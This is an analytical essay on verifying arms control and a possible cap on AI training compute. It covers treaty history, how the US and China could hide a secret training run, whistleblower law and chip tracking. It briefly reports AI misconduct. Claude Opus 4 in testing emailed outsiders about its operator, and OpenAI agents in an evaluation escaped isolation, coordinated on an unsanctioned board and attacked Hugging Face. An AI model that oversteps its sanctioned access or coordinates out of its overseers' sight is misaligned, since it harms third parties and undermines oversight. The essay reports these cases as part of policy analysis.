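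On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that no changes could make it acceptable. Mahley (2001), in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, gave three main reasons:

- The protocol would not catch cheats. The United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, and inspectors would visit only a few, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat.
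- It would endanger defences against germ weapons. The United States had the largest such programme that any country in the talks had described, and so had the most to lose.
- It would expose commercial secrets. A plant's capacity might show how much a company expected to sell, and the arrangement of its equipment might show how it kept costs down.

Mahley added that if a company used its right to hide things, it could attract false accusations that it could disprove only by revealing what it had hidden. The visitors' suspicions in the American trial suggest that this was a real risk.

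Critics thought the objections about secrecy were weak. Rosenberg points out that the draft protocol was less intrusive than the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States had already joined. The draft required no confidential information in declarations, allowed no sampling on ordinary visits and gave the host control over access. American drug plants already admitted inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration and from countries that bought their products. European drug companies, some of which belonged to the same multinationals, had helped their governments develop policies that supported the protocol.

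Rosenberg also accuses American officials of complaining about weaknesses they had created. The United States had insisted on exempting many biodefence sites from declaration, and then objected that the draft didn't cover all relevant facilities. Pearson, Dando and Sims make the same criticism in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (2001). They add that opponents of the Chemical Weapons Convention had predicted that routine inspections would do similar damage to innocent companies, and that this damage had not happened.

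Mahley's stronger argument is that random visits to a small share of sites would have missed most secret work. Rosenberg replies that the visits were meant to make cheating harder. A government could no longer safely hide a weapons programme inside a declared commercial plant, and would have to build a secret plant, which spies and satellites might find. On balance Mahley's critics have the better case, because the draft would have provided at least some evidence, while the convention provided almost none.

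The industry's responsibility for the decision is less clear. Rosenberg says that officials encouraged companies to complain and used their complaints as cover for other concerns. The Pentagon and the CIA had secret biodefence projects to protect, including some that the New York Times revealed six weeks after Mahley's speech. PhRMA had also accepted much of the plan, and the government could have overruled its remaining objections.

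The rejection isolated the United States. Pearson and his co-authors report that over 50 of the roughly 55 countries in the talks had just supported using Tóth's draft as the basis for a final agreement. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that the talks then collapsed. They might have failed anyway, because China, Cuba, Iran, Libya and Pakistan also had serious objections. But Rosenberg had warned before the speech that these countries were using the American position as a shield. The rejection spared them from saying whether they would accept inspectors.

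### Why refusing inspection is different from cheating

None of these decisions was covert cheating. In 1987 the United States withdrew a proposal that nobody had yet signed, and in 2001 it declined to join a new agreement. A president who blocked a challenge inspection under the 1998 law would be openly violating the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the building closed to inspectors might contain no chemical weapons.

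A state that refuses inspection withholds evidence that it is complying. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its treaty partner is cheating, that 80 percent of cheats and 60 percent of honest states refuse inspection, and that inspectors catch 70 percent of the cheats they visit. If the partner refuses, the chance that it is cheating rises only to about 13 percent. If it admits inspectors and they find nothing, the chance falls to about 2 percent. Refusal therefore makes an honest state look only slightly more suspicious, but it loses the chance to greatly reduce its partner's doubts.

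If only 10 percent of honest states refused inspections, a refusal would raise the chance that a state was cheating to 47 percent. But when honest states often refuse, to protect military secrets or their companies, cheats can refuse too without attracting much suspicion.

Newspapers and public budgets help outsiders watch a democracy, but they are much less useful for checking a private laboratory that doesn't have to publish its research plans and whose employees have signed confidentiality agreements.

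## Who could keep a secret AI project in the United States and China

Private laboratories do most of the leading AI work in both the United States and China. No agreement limits this work yet, but the two governments could agree to cap the compute that anyone may use to train a single model. One of them could then cheat by secretly ordering a company or a state laboratory to exceed the cap, or by doing nothing when it learns that a company has exceeded it. How long the breach stayed hidden would depend on how many people understood it and what they risked by talking.

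### How many people would have to know

Training a large model takes researchers who choose its design and data, engineers who keep tens of thousands of chips running, and people who fund the work. Most of them needn't know that the project breaks a limit. The power company sees only how much electricity a data centre draws, and a technician can replace broken chips without knowing what they compute. Someone would need to know the size of the model and the amount of training data to work out the total computation. Managers could obscure that total by recording one long training run as several shorter ones.

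Author lists are a better guide to how many people work on one AI model than the total staff of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which each employ thousands. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 credits more than 3,000 people. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, credits about 200. A secret project could probably limit knowledge of the breach to a few hundred people. If 200 people knew, the chance of exposure within three years would be 0.2 percent or 14 percent, depending on which of Grimes's two leak rates is used.

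As AI does more of the work, companies also need fewer people, which leaves fewer who could expose a secret project. In its October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. But an AI model may also reveal secrets. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, the model sometimes emailed journalists or the police about apparent crimes by the company it was working for. A government that ordered a breach would presumably insist that the developer train this behaviour out first.

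### What American companies already keep secret

American companies often have stronger models than the ones they sell. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture in geometry, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. That November a startup used a non-public Anthropic model to prove a longstanding conjecture about quantum computing, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*. Outsiders learned what these models could do because somebody wanted to publish the results.

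Companies can also disclose very little about how they train their models. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, the hardware and the amount of compute, citing competition and safety. A foreign government checking compliance with a compute cap would learn almost nothing from such a report.

Employees know more, but they sign confidentiality agreements. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024. He risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which backed down after press coverage. That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns.

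An employee who breaks a confidentiality agreement risks a lawsuit. Government contracts can add criminal penalties, because an employee with a security clearance who reveals classified information risks prison.

A company can refuse government work, but a president who wanted help breaking a treaty could ask another company. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) accused Anthropic of being unwilling to offer its services for lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. It also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On 27 August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. But by mid-June the department had already moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows to other companies'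 models, Fortune (2026) reported.

### Whistleblower protection for American AI staff

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is the most important American law on reporting dangers from advanced AI. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025), certain developers must publish a safety framework, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. The assessments cover models used only inside a company, so state officials may learn something about models the public has never seen.

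The law also protects employees who warn regulators or their employer about a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law itself, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It does not protect those who go to a newspaper. Sayidali and colleagues point out that a risk counts as catastrophic only if it could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. The final text covers employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, which may well exclude an engineer who runs a secret training project.

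SB 53 is especially ill suited to a breach ordered by the federal government. Exceeding a compute cap needn't endanger 50 people, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". A treaty breach may be lawful in this sense, because American courts enforce many treaties only after Congress writes them into domestic law.

The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would do more. It would protect staff who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. They could report to members of Congress as well as to regulators, which matters because federal regulators might answer to the president who ordered the breach.

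Congress had not passed these protections by mid-November 2026. Legisletter's *S. 1792* shows no action on the bill since the day Grassley introduced it, when it was referred to a Senate committee. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The House passed its version on 22 July while the Senate remained stalled, according to MeriTalk. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, was still calling for a final bill on 17 November.

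Congress might reduce the existing protection. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, possibly including parts of SB 53.

### What came out in 2026

American AI companies struggled to keep secrets in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, METR, an independent evaluator, published an investigation which found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*).

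A treaty breach would be easier to hide than this attack was, because the attack had an outside victim, Hugging Face, that could go public. A training run over an agreed limit needn't involve anyone else's computers. METR also has no legal power to demand a company's records, so an investigation like this one depends on the company's cooperation, and a company working on a secret government project would be unlikely to give it.

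California can compel evidence through its courts and doesn't take orders from the president. But the federal government can invoke the state secrets privilege, which allows a judge to exclude evidence if disclosing it would harm national security. A state lawsuit could therefore more easily expose a breach that the federal government was quietly tolerating than one it had classified.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is also investigating. It confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. But the FTC would be a poor check on a breach that the president wanted. President Trump dismissed its Democratic commissioners in 2025, and a president could press the remaining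 ones to drop an inquiry.

Employees spoke out too. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. Digital Market Reports reported that by early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left, calling the company's culture "broken". These resignations suggest that some people at the leading companies would object strongly to a secret breach. But they didn't have to reveal a technical secret, let alone a classified one, to make these criticisms.

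Such people may also become rarer inside the companies. On 8 October, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to quit. If many do, those who remain will probably be less likely to report a violation.

Investors also get information about AI companies. Anthropic filed publicly for a stock market listing on 26 October, and Channelchek's *Anthropic Files for IPO as Revenue Surges to $16.3 Billion* describes the filing as the most detailed look yet at the company's finances. But company accounts are a poor way to find a treaty violation, because a company with billions in revenue and huge computing bills could easily absorb the cost of a secret training run. Securities rules also keep classified information out of public filings.

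### What outsiders can learn about Chinese AI

Chinese companies often publish more about their models than American ones do. DeepSeek's report on V3 states that the model uses 37 billion parameters, the numbers that a company adjusts in training, to process each token (a short piece of text). The company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The standard estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters in use and D is the number of tokens. For V3 this gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a thirtieth of the level at which SB 53 starts to apply.

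DeepSeek also reported using about 2.8 million hours of chip time. Together these figures imply that each chip performed about 330 trillion operations per second, roughly a third of its rated speed, which is believable. To understate its compute, a company would have to report several false figures that are consistent with each other.

Many Chinese companies also let anyone download their models' weights, the parameter values after training. Outsiders can count the parameters and test what the model can do. But they can't tell from the weights alone how many tokens the model was trained on, which they need to know to calculate the training compute. They also can't rule out that the company has a stronger model it hasn't released. If a company used a secret large model to help train a small public one, the public model might be suspiciously good, but better training methods could have the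 same effect.

China's registration rules reveal little more, because they exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public in China. Since August 2023, companies have had to register chatbots and similar public services with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, if those services could influence public opinion. On paper, California has a better right to information about internal models than these rules give Chinese officials, though the officials have many other ways to ask for it.

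China's state-backed laboratories aren't always more secretive than its companies. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence both publish papers and release models. But this openness depends on the government's consent, as it did with supercomputers. The government stopped Chinese institutions from entering their fastest machines in the Top500, an international ranking, but by 2021 foreign specialists believed that China had two computers faster than any on the list. They inferred this largely from papers and conference talks by Chinese scientists who wanted credit for their research.

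### Party committees, state secrets and travel limits

China's Communist Party requires a party unit in any organisation with at least three full party members, including private companies. In state laboratories and universities, party committees usually have formal authority over major decisions. Their power in private companies varies, and the party secretary may be one of the company's managers. Either way, the party has people inside who can report to officials and pass on instructions. They are unlikely to tell the public about a secret project, since members swear to keep the party's secrets when they join.

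Chinese officials still don't know everything that companies do. In September 2026 the Cyberspace Administration was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had passed users' requests to the American model Claude, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни* (2026). A Chinese company could likewise exceed a compute cap with a local government's help while national leaders didn't know, or chose not to find out.

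If China's national leaders ordered the breach, they could hide it under the state secrets law. The revised law, in effect since May 2024, covers science and technology and gives officials wide discretion over what to classify. People who work with state secrets need permission to travel abroad, and restrictions continue for a period after they leave the job. Anyone who gives state secrets to foreigners can face life in prison, or death in the most serious cases. A Chinese researcher who discovered a breach would have no independent court or opposition legislator to turn to.

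The Chinese government has also made it harder for AI researchers to leave the country. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* reported in May 2026 that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. Officials decide whom to restrict based on strategic value rather than seniority or employer, according to Gulf News' *China imposes travel limits on AI workers at private firms*.

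By late September, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval to travel, even for short trips, according to the Taiwanese news report *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026). Separate rules that took effect that month let officials bar people from leaving China for breaking technology export rules and endangering its "industrial or technological security". The political scientist Chong Ja Ian warns in *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (The New Indian Express, 2026) that officials can define such offences vaguely and adjust them easily.

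These limits block one of the main ways outsiders have learned about hidden weapons programmes. Vladimir Pasechnik, the Soviet germ-weapons scientist, defected during a work trip to France, which a strict travel ban might have prevented. A scientist whose family has to stay at home also has more to lose by defecting. But the restrictions aren't evidence that China is hiding anything. InternetUA links them to fears of losing technology and talent after the American company Meta bought the Chinese AI company Manus for $2 billion, a deal Beijing later forced Meta to undo.

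Chinese secrets sometimes get out anyway. In February 2024 someone anonymously posted hundreds of internal documents from I-Soon, a private contractor that hacked foreign targets for Chinese security agencies. They included contracts, and messages in which employees complained about their pay. Documents could also leak from a private AI company with unhappy employees, although casual readers would find a model's compute total much less interesting than a list of hacked governments.

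### Three ways to organise a secret project

A government could let a company carry out the breach, use a classified state laboratory, or put the project in a third country. The numbers below are rough guesses for one training run over the cap, on the assumption that managers limit who sees the total compute but can't run the project without telling the senior technical staff.

| Arrangement | Who understands the breach | Who can object | Who can publish |
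|---|---|---|---|
| American company with official consent | 200–1,000 staff, and up to 50 officials | Executives, directors and staff; Congress and state officials if they learn of it | Staff who risk a lawsuit, or prison if the work is classified; the press |
| Chinese company with official consent | 100–500 staff, and up to 50 officials | Senior party leaders; executives in private | Defectors and anonymous leakers |
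| American classified laboratory | 200–1,000 people with clearances | Senior officials, inspectors general and a few legislators | Leakers who risk prison; a later government |
| Chinese state laboratory | 100–1,000 people | Senior party and military leaders | Defectors and anonymous leakers |
| Site in a Gulf state | The home country's team, plus 20–100 people in the host country | The home country's objectors, and the host's rulers | The home country's leakers, and foreign staff once they have left |

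These arrangements differ more in what insiders can safely do about a secret project than in how many people know about it. An American company acting with the government's quiet consent is the most likely to be exposed. If the government merely tolerates the breach, it may have no grounds to classify anything, and the company's staff will have read about the cap in the news. Some would ask why the company was ignoring it. The company could falsely claim a legal exemption, but its own lawyers would have to go along with the claim.

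The Gulf might seem to either government like a better place for a secret AI project than its own territory, since the region has plenty of money and energy, and its monarchies tolerate little criticism from the press. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 is building. Much of the workforce in the Gulf monarchies is foreign, and workers who could lose their residence permits have a strong reason to keep quiet.

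But a host government learns the secret and can use it as leverage. Contractors can talk too, as Junkers did about the German army's factory near Moscow. A data centre in the Gulf would involve builders, chip suppliers and cloud companies, any of which could do the same. The American government licenses exports of advanced chips to the region, so a Chinese project that used those chips would leave records in Washington.

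China could reduce this risk by hiding the purpose of the work from its hosts, since the owner of a rented data centre may know little about what a customer is training. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives and used rented servers there to train a model. This broke no arms control agreement. China's travel limits wouldn't prevent a secret project of this kind, because the officials who restrict researchers' travel can also approve it.

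### If the United States classified its AI work

Moving American AI work into classified programmes would remove much of a democracy's advantage in exposing a breach. Researchers could no longer describe their work when they resigned, and METR could investigate only with the government's permission. Investors and state courts would see very little, and even Congress might learn little, because the Pentagon can limit briefings on its most sensitive programmes to the senior members of a few committees. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes proposed new reporting requirements for large AI contractors, but the defence secretary, who might have approved the breach, would design them.

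The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, shows how well a government can hide a project from its own country's institutions. At its peak it employed about 125,000 people, most of whom didn't know what they were making. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating military spending, began asking about one of its plants. The secretary of war asked him to stop, and he did. Truman learned what the project was for only after he became president in April 1945.

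Soviet intelligence knew much more about the Manhattan Project than Truman did, because it had spies inside. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov also noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. A rival would probably notice if leading AI researchers stopped publishing because they had joined a secret government programme. It wouldn't know what they were building, but it could start trying to find out.

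A sudden move would also be hard to conceal because many of the best AI researchers in the United States are foreign, and foreigners can't normally get security clearances. MacroPolo, an American research group, examined top researchers who had papers at a major AI conference in 2022. Among those working in the United States, 38 percent had taken their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. Many of the researchers who came from abroad have since become citizens, but a classified project would still have to leave out a lot of talented people, who would know that their colleagues had left.

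Some American checks would still work on a classified project. Officials can disagree about whether a programme is legal, as they did over the germ-weapons projects, and inspectors general can receive complaints about classified work. A new president can also reveal what an earlier one hid. In December 1993 the Clinton administration disclosed 204 nuclear tests that earlier administrations had kept secret, some of them about 30 years old. Those tests violated no treaty, but disclosing a breach 30 years later would do little to protect a treaty partner.

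The United States has no general law that makes AI research secret from the moment someone does it, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear weapon design. Unless Congress passes one, researchers without clearances can publish what they work out themselves, and courts will rarely stop a newspaper from printing it. If only part of a company's work is classified, staff elsewhere in the company may notice that chips and colleagues have disappeared from their own projects. A foreign government would be more likely to hear about a breach of an agreement from those employees than from anyone inside a separate state laboratory.

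## Which states would be likeliest to break limits on AI

No treaty limits frontier AI (the most capable models), so a secret training run in the United States or China would not currently violate one. The two governments discussed AI in 2026, but mostly how to keep talking and warn each other of accidents. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the proposal left out export controls on chips. Later that week, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up such a channel and a dialogue on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as saying the dialogue is "to exchange views on risks and benefits". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the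 summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

Bessent said in November that the United States and China also expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Trump said the United States would oppose anything that would "control and stifle" the technology (Prokerala, *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026).

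The closest thing to a limit came out of the same meeting. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That would restrict how armies use AI, but not how powerful a model anyone may build. It would also be very hard to check, because a command post where an officer weighs each recommendation looks the same from outside as one where the officer approves them all.

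### A cap on training runs

A cap on large training runs is a better test case, because researchers have worked out in some detail what it would prohibit and how to check it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a strict version. It was drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites.

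DeepSeek-V3, released in 2024, took about three times as much computation as this draft would allow. At DeepSeek's speed per chip, 16 chips would take about six years to reach the limit, and 1,000 chips would take five weeks.

### The argument from secrecy

The case for expecting secretive states to cheat on such a cap has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some governments can hide a large training run better than others.
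2. A government that can hide a run has less reason to fear punishment for it.
3. Secretive governments want the forbidden model as much as open ones do, and are as able to build it.
4. So secretive governments are more likely to cheat.

People who make this argument usually add that autocracies keep secrets best, and conclude that China would be more likely to cheat than the United States.

The link between secrecy and punishment is sound, and Coe and Vaynman's model supports it, but the premise of equal motives and abilities is doubtful.

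North Korea hides things from outsiders better than almost any other state, but it has no realistic way to get enough chips to train a frontier model. Scher and colleagues (2025) treat the United States and China as the centres of most frontier AI development, and expect that a coalition of the two could bring in or suppress the rest. The practical question therefore concerns these two countries, and statistical patterns across dozens of nuclear programmes are a weak guide to comparing them. China's treaty record is mixed enough to support either side of the argument.

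The United States also starts ahead of China. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They concede that their agreement would give up the American lead. The leading country may gain the most from cheating because it is closest to what the cap is meant to prevent.

The worked example from Coe and Vaynman's model can show how large a lead would have to be to matter. In that example, outsiders had a 30 percent chance in each period of noticing secret work in the open state and a 5 percent chance in the closed one. Suppose the two states also differ in λ, the chance that one period of secret work succeeds, and everything else stays the same. The open state then cheats if its λ is above about 21 percent, and the closed state complies if its λ is below about 6 percent. The open state is therefore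 the only cheat only if it is at least about three and a half times as likely to succeed as its rival.

A lead of a few months probably isn't enough for that, but a large advantage in chips might be. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said that the most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy under licence is the second-tier H200, and that China's own chips are "probably many years behind". He was defending American export controls, so he had an interest in saying this. But a country with many more chips can also divert some to a secret project with less disruption to everything else.

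The follower also has a motive to cheat. If the leader stopped at the cap and the follower secretly continued, the follower could overtake it within a year or so. Overtaking may be worth more to the follower than a longer lead is worth to the leader. Nobody knows which country's motive would be stronger. It depends partly on whether being first brings a lasting advantage or one that the other side erases in six months.

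The American government can also leave an agreement instead of cheating on it. It has openly withdrawn from several arms control treaties, and a president who decided that a cap on AI was making the country lose its lead could do the same. Its partners should probably expect withdrawal more than a hidden programme.

The premise about secrecy is also weaker than it looks, because company confidentiality already hides a lot of American AI work and classification would hide much more. In the original example, the open state cheats if the chance of detection is below 11 percent. If moving the work into a classified laboratory cut that chance from 30 percent to 10 percent, the open state would cheat as well.

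### Why the technology resists limits in any country

Some technologies are hard to control whoever owns them. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) attributes this to two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. A technology that is hard to distinguish needs closer inspection, while high integration makes inspection more dangerous because inspectors will also see much that they did not come to inspect. In such cases, the technology itself causes the transparency–security trade-off.

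Vaynman and Volpe expect arms control to fail when a technology is both indistinguishable and highly integrated, a combination they call the "dead zone". They tested the idea on 24 kinds of weapons and weapon platforms. Five were in the dead zone for at least part of their history: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970. Governments reached an agreement on only one of the five, biotechnology, and that agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, had no effective verification.

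Between 1978 and 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union tried three times to agree on limits to anti-satellite weapons, and failed. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also destroy it, and Soviet negotiators kept asking to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. Only inspections could have settled whether a spacecraft was a weapon. But the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections could create an "unacceptable risk", because by then American forces and businesses relied on satellites.

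AI falls outside this test because Vaynman and Volpe exclude technologies that only support or improve weapons. They say that most of these technologies would count as indistinguishable and highly integrated, and that no agreement limits them. They don't treat this as further proof of their theory, because governments had little to gain from limiting most of them.

By their criteria, AI seems to belong in the dead zone. The same chips can train a forbidden model one month and answer customers' questions the next. Banks, hospitals and intelligence agencies may share a data centre, and an inspector with access to a model's weights could steal the product of billions of dollars of research.

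One advantage of a cap on training over a ban on military AI, though, is that inspectors would need to establish how much computation took place but not what it was for. Nuclear inspections work in a similar way. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors account for the material, and governments don't have to agree about intentions. But those inspections were tolerable because nuclear plants, unlike data centres, are separate from the rest of the economy.

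Distinguishability can also change. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the success of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, but Vaynman and Volpe think changes in the rockets mattered more. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union launched missiles and spacecraft from similar pads with the same boosters. By about 1970 it was putting missiles in underground silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and still used open pads. American analysts could then tell the two apart, and the United States stopped demanding inspections.

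Engineers might be able to separate permitted from forbidden computing in a similar way. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest restricting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry answers to users, but not the constant exchange of updates that a large training run needs. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing equipment. Inspectors would need physical access to check it, but would not have to see any code.

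### What outsiders could see

Violations are much easier to see if negotiators set a high cap. A cluster of 1,000 H100 chips would fit in an ordinary warehouse and uses about 1.4 megawatts with its cooling, roughly as much as 1,000 American homes. Such a cluster could break the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in five weeks. If the cap were a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷, a violator with 100,000 chips would need almost a year and about 140 megawatts. A site that size has its own electrical substation and rows of cooling equipment that a satellite can photograph.

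People who are most worried about AI want a low cap on computation, because nobody knows how much would produce a dangerous model. But the lower the cap, the easier it is for the other side to break it in secret.

A cheat could also spread a training run over several sites, so Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for hidden data centres. Chips are closer to the activity the agreement limits, and very few companies can make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could start from factory records or declared stocks and then check that the chips stayed where they were.

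The count of chips would have to be extremely accurate. Suppose a country owns a million chips and inspectors account for 99 percent of them. The missing 10,000 could exceed a cap of 10²⁴ operations in three and a half days, or a cap of 10²⁶ in almost a year.

Research is even harder to observe. Better algorithms let developers get more capable models from the same amount of computation, and a few dozen people could work on them using experiments too small for any cap to cover. A government could obey the limit on training and still get much of what the limit was meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban some kinds of AI research and check compliance largely through interviews and whistleblowers. This part of an agreement would depend most on regime type, because almost all the evidence would come from the people doing the research.

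### Equal conduct, unequal trust

Suppose that a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its partner is cheating on the cap. A year passes and nobody raises an alarm. If an alarm is never false, the chance that the partner is cheating undetected is

c(1 − d) / [c(1 − d) + (1 − c)]

where c is the initial chance of cheating and d is the chance that outsiders would have detected it.

If 10 out of 100 open countries cheat and d = 0.8, outsiders would catch 8, leaving 2 hidden cheats among the 92 countries still in good standing, or about 2 percent. If 10 out of 100 closed countries cheat and d = 0.2, outsiders would catch only 2, leaving 8 hidden cheats among 98, or about 8 percent.

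Open and closed states cheat equally often in this example. But partners have four times as much reason to suspect a compliant closed state as a compliant open one, because a lack of reported cheating is weak evidence of compliance in a country where nobody can speak out.

A closed country can earn the same trust, but more slowly. If continued cheating has an independent 20 percent chance of being detected each year, the estimated probability that the country is cheating would fall to 2 percent after about seven years without a detection. The open country reached that level in one year. Seven years may be too long to help with AI, where the leading models change every few months.

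Verification can close the gap faster. If inspections caught 75 percent of the violations that would otherwise stay hidden, the chance of detection in the closed country would rise from 20 to 80 percent, and the gap would disappear. China could therefore, in principle, be as trustworthy a partner as the United States without changing its political system.

The result also depends on the starting estimate. If the open country is ahead in the race and its partner puts the initial chance of cheating at 30 percent instead of 10, a year with no sign of cheating lowers that estimate to about 8 percent, the same as for the closed country. Chinese officials who think the United States would do anything to stay ahead could reasonably find American openness no more reassuring than Americans find Chinese promises.

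### Checks that need an open society, and checks that don't

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI, drawing on earlier research and interviews with 18 experts. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence services. The other three use security features inside AI chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. Baker and colleagues think each of the six could eventually provide separate evidence of compliance. The table combines their estimates with Scher and Thiergart's.

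| Check | What it needs in the inspected country | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who can report safely | Baker and colleagues: ready to use, effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews with staff | Staff who dare to answer honestly | Baker and colleagues: simple, effectiveness unclear |
| Foreign intelligence | No consent, but openness helps | Baker and colleagues: already in use, effectiveness unclear |
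| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Government consent | Scher and Thiergart: possible immediately |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Government consent | Scher and Thiergart: minor changes to existing technology |
| Devices attached to chips | Government consent | Scher and Thiergart: under two years to design and test one version |
| Security features inside chips | Government consent and a trusted supplier | Baker and colleagues: unsolved technical problems |
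| Satellite images | Nothing | Baker and colleagues: a supplement to the others |

Checks that rely on staff could start soonest, since they need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart call whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, saying that whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are, and that interviews depend on how well accomplices can lie.

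The more cautious view seems right for a closed state, where staff risk more by talking. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programmes that take only narrow reports and keep them out of the press, which should make governments more willing to accept the programmes. They also consider how to protect whistleblowers from the state, but an outside body has few ways to protect someone whose family lives under that government.

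Interviews worked poorly as a way to check compliance in Iraq. In January 2003 the UN's chief weapons inspector, Hans Blix, reported that the Iraqis his team had asked to interview in private would speak only with an official present. Iraq had no active weapons programmes by then, so their reluctance reflected fear of the government and was very weak evidence about weapons.

An agreement that relied mainly on such checks would make the United States easier to watch but leave China almost as hard to watch as before. American negotiators would have reason to reject it as one-sided, and Chinese negotiators might like it for the same reason.

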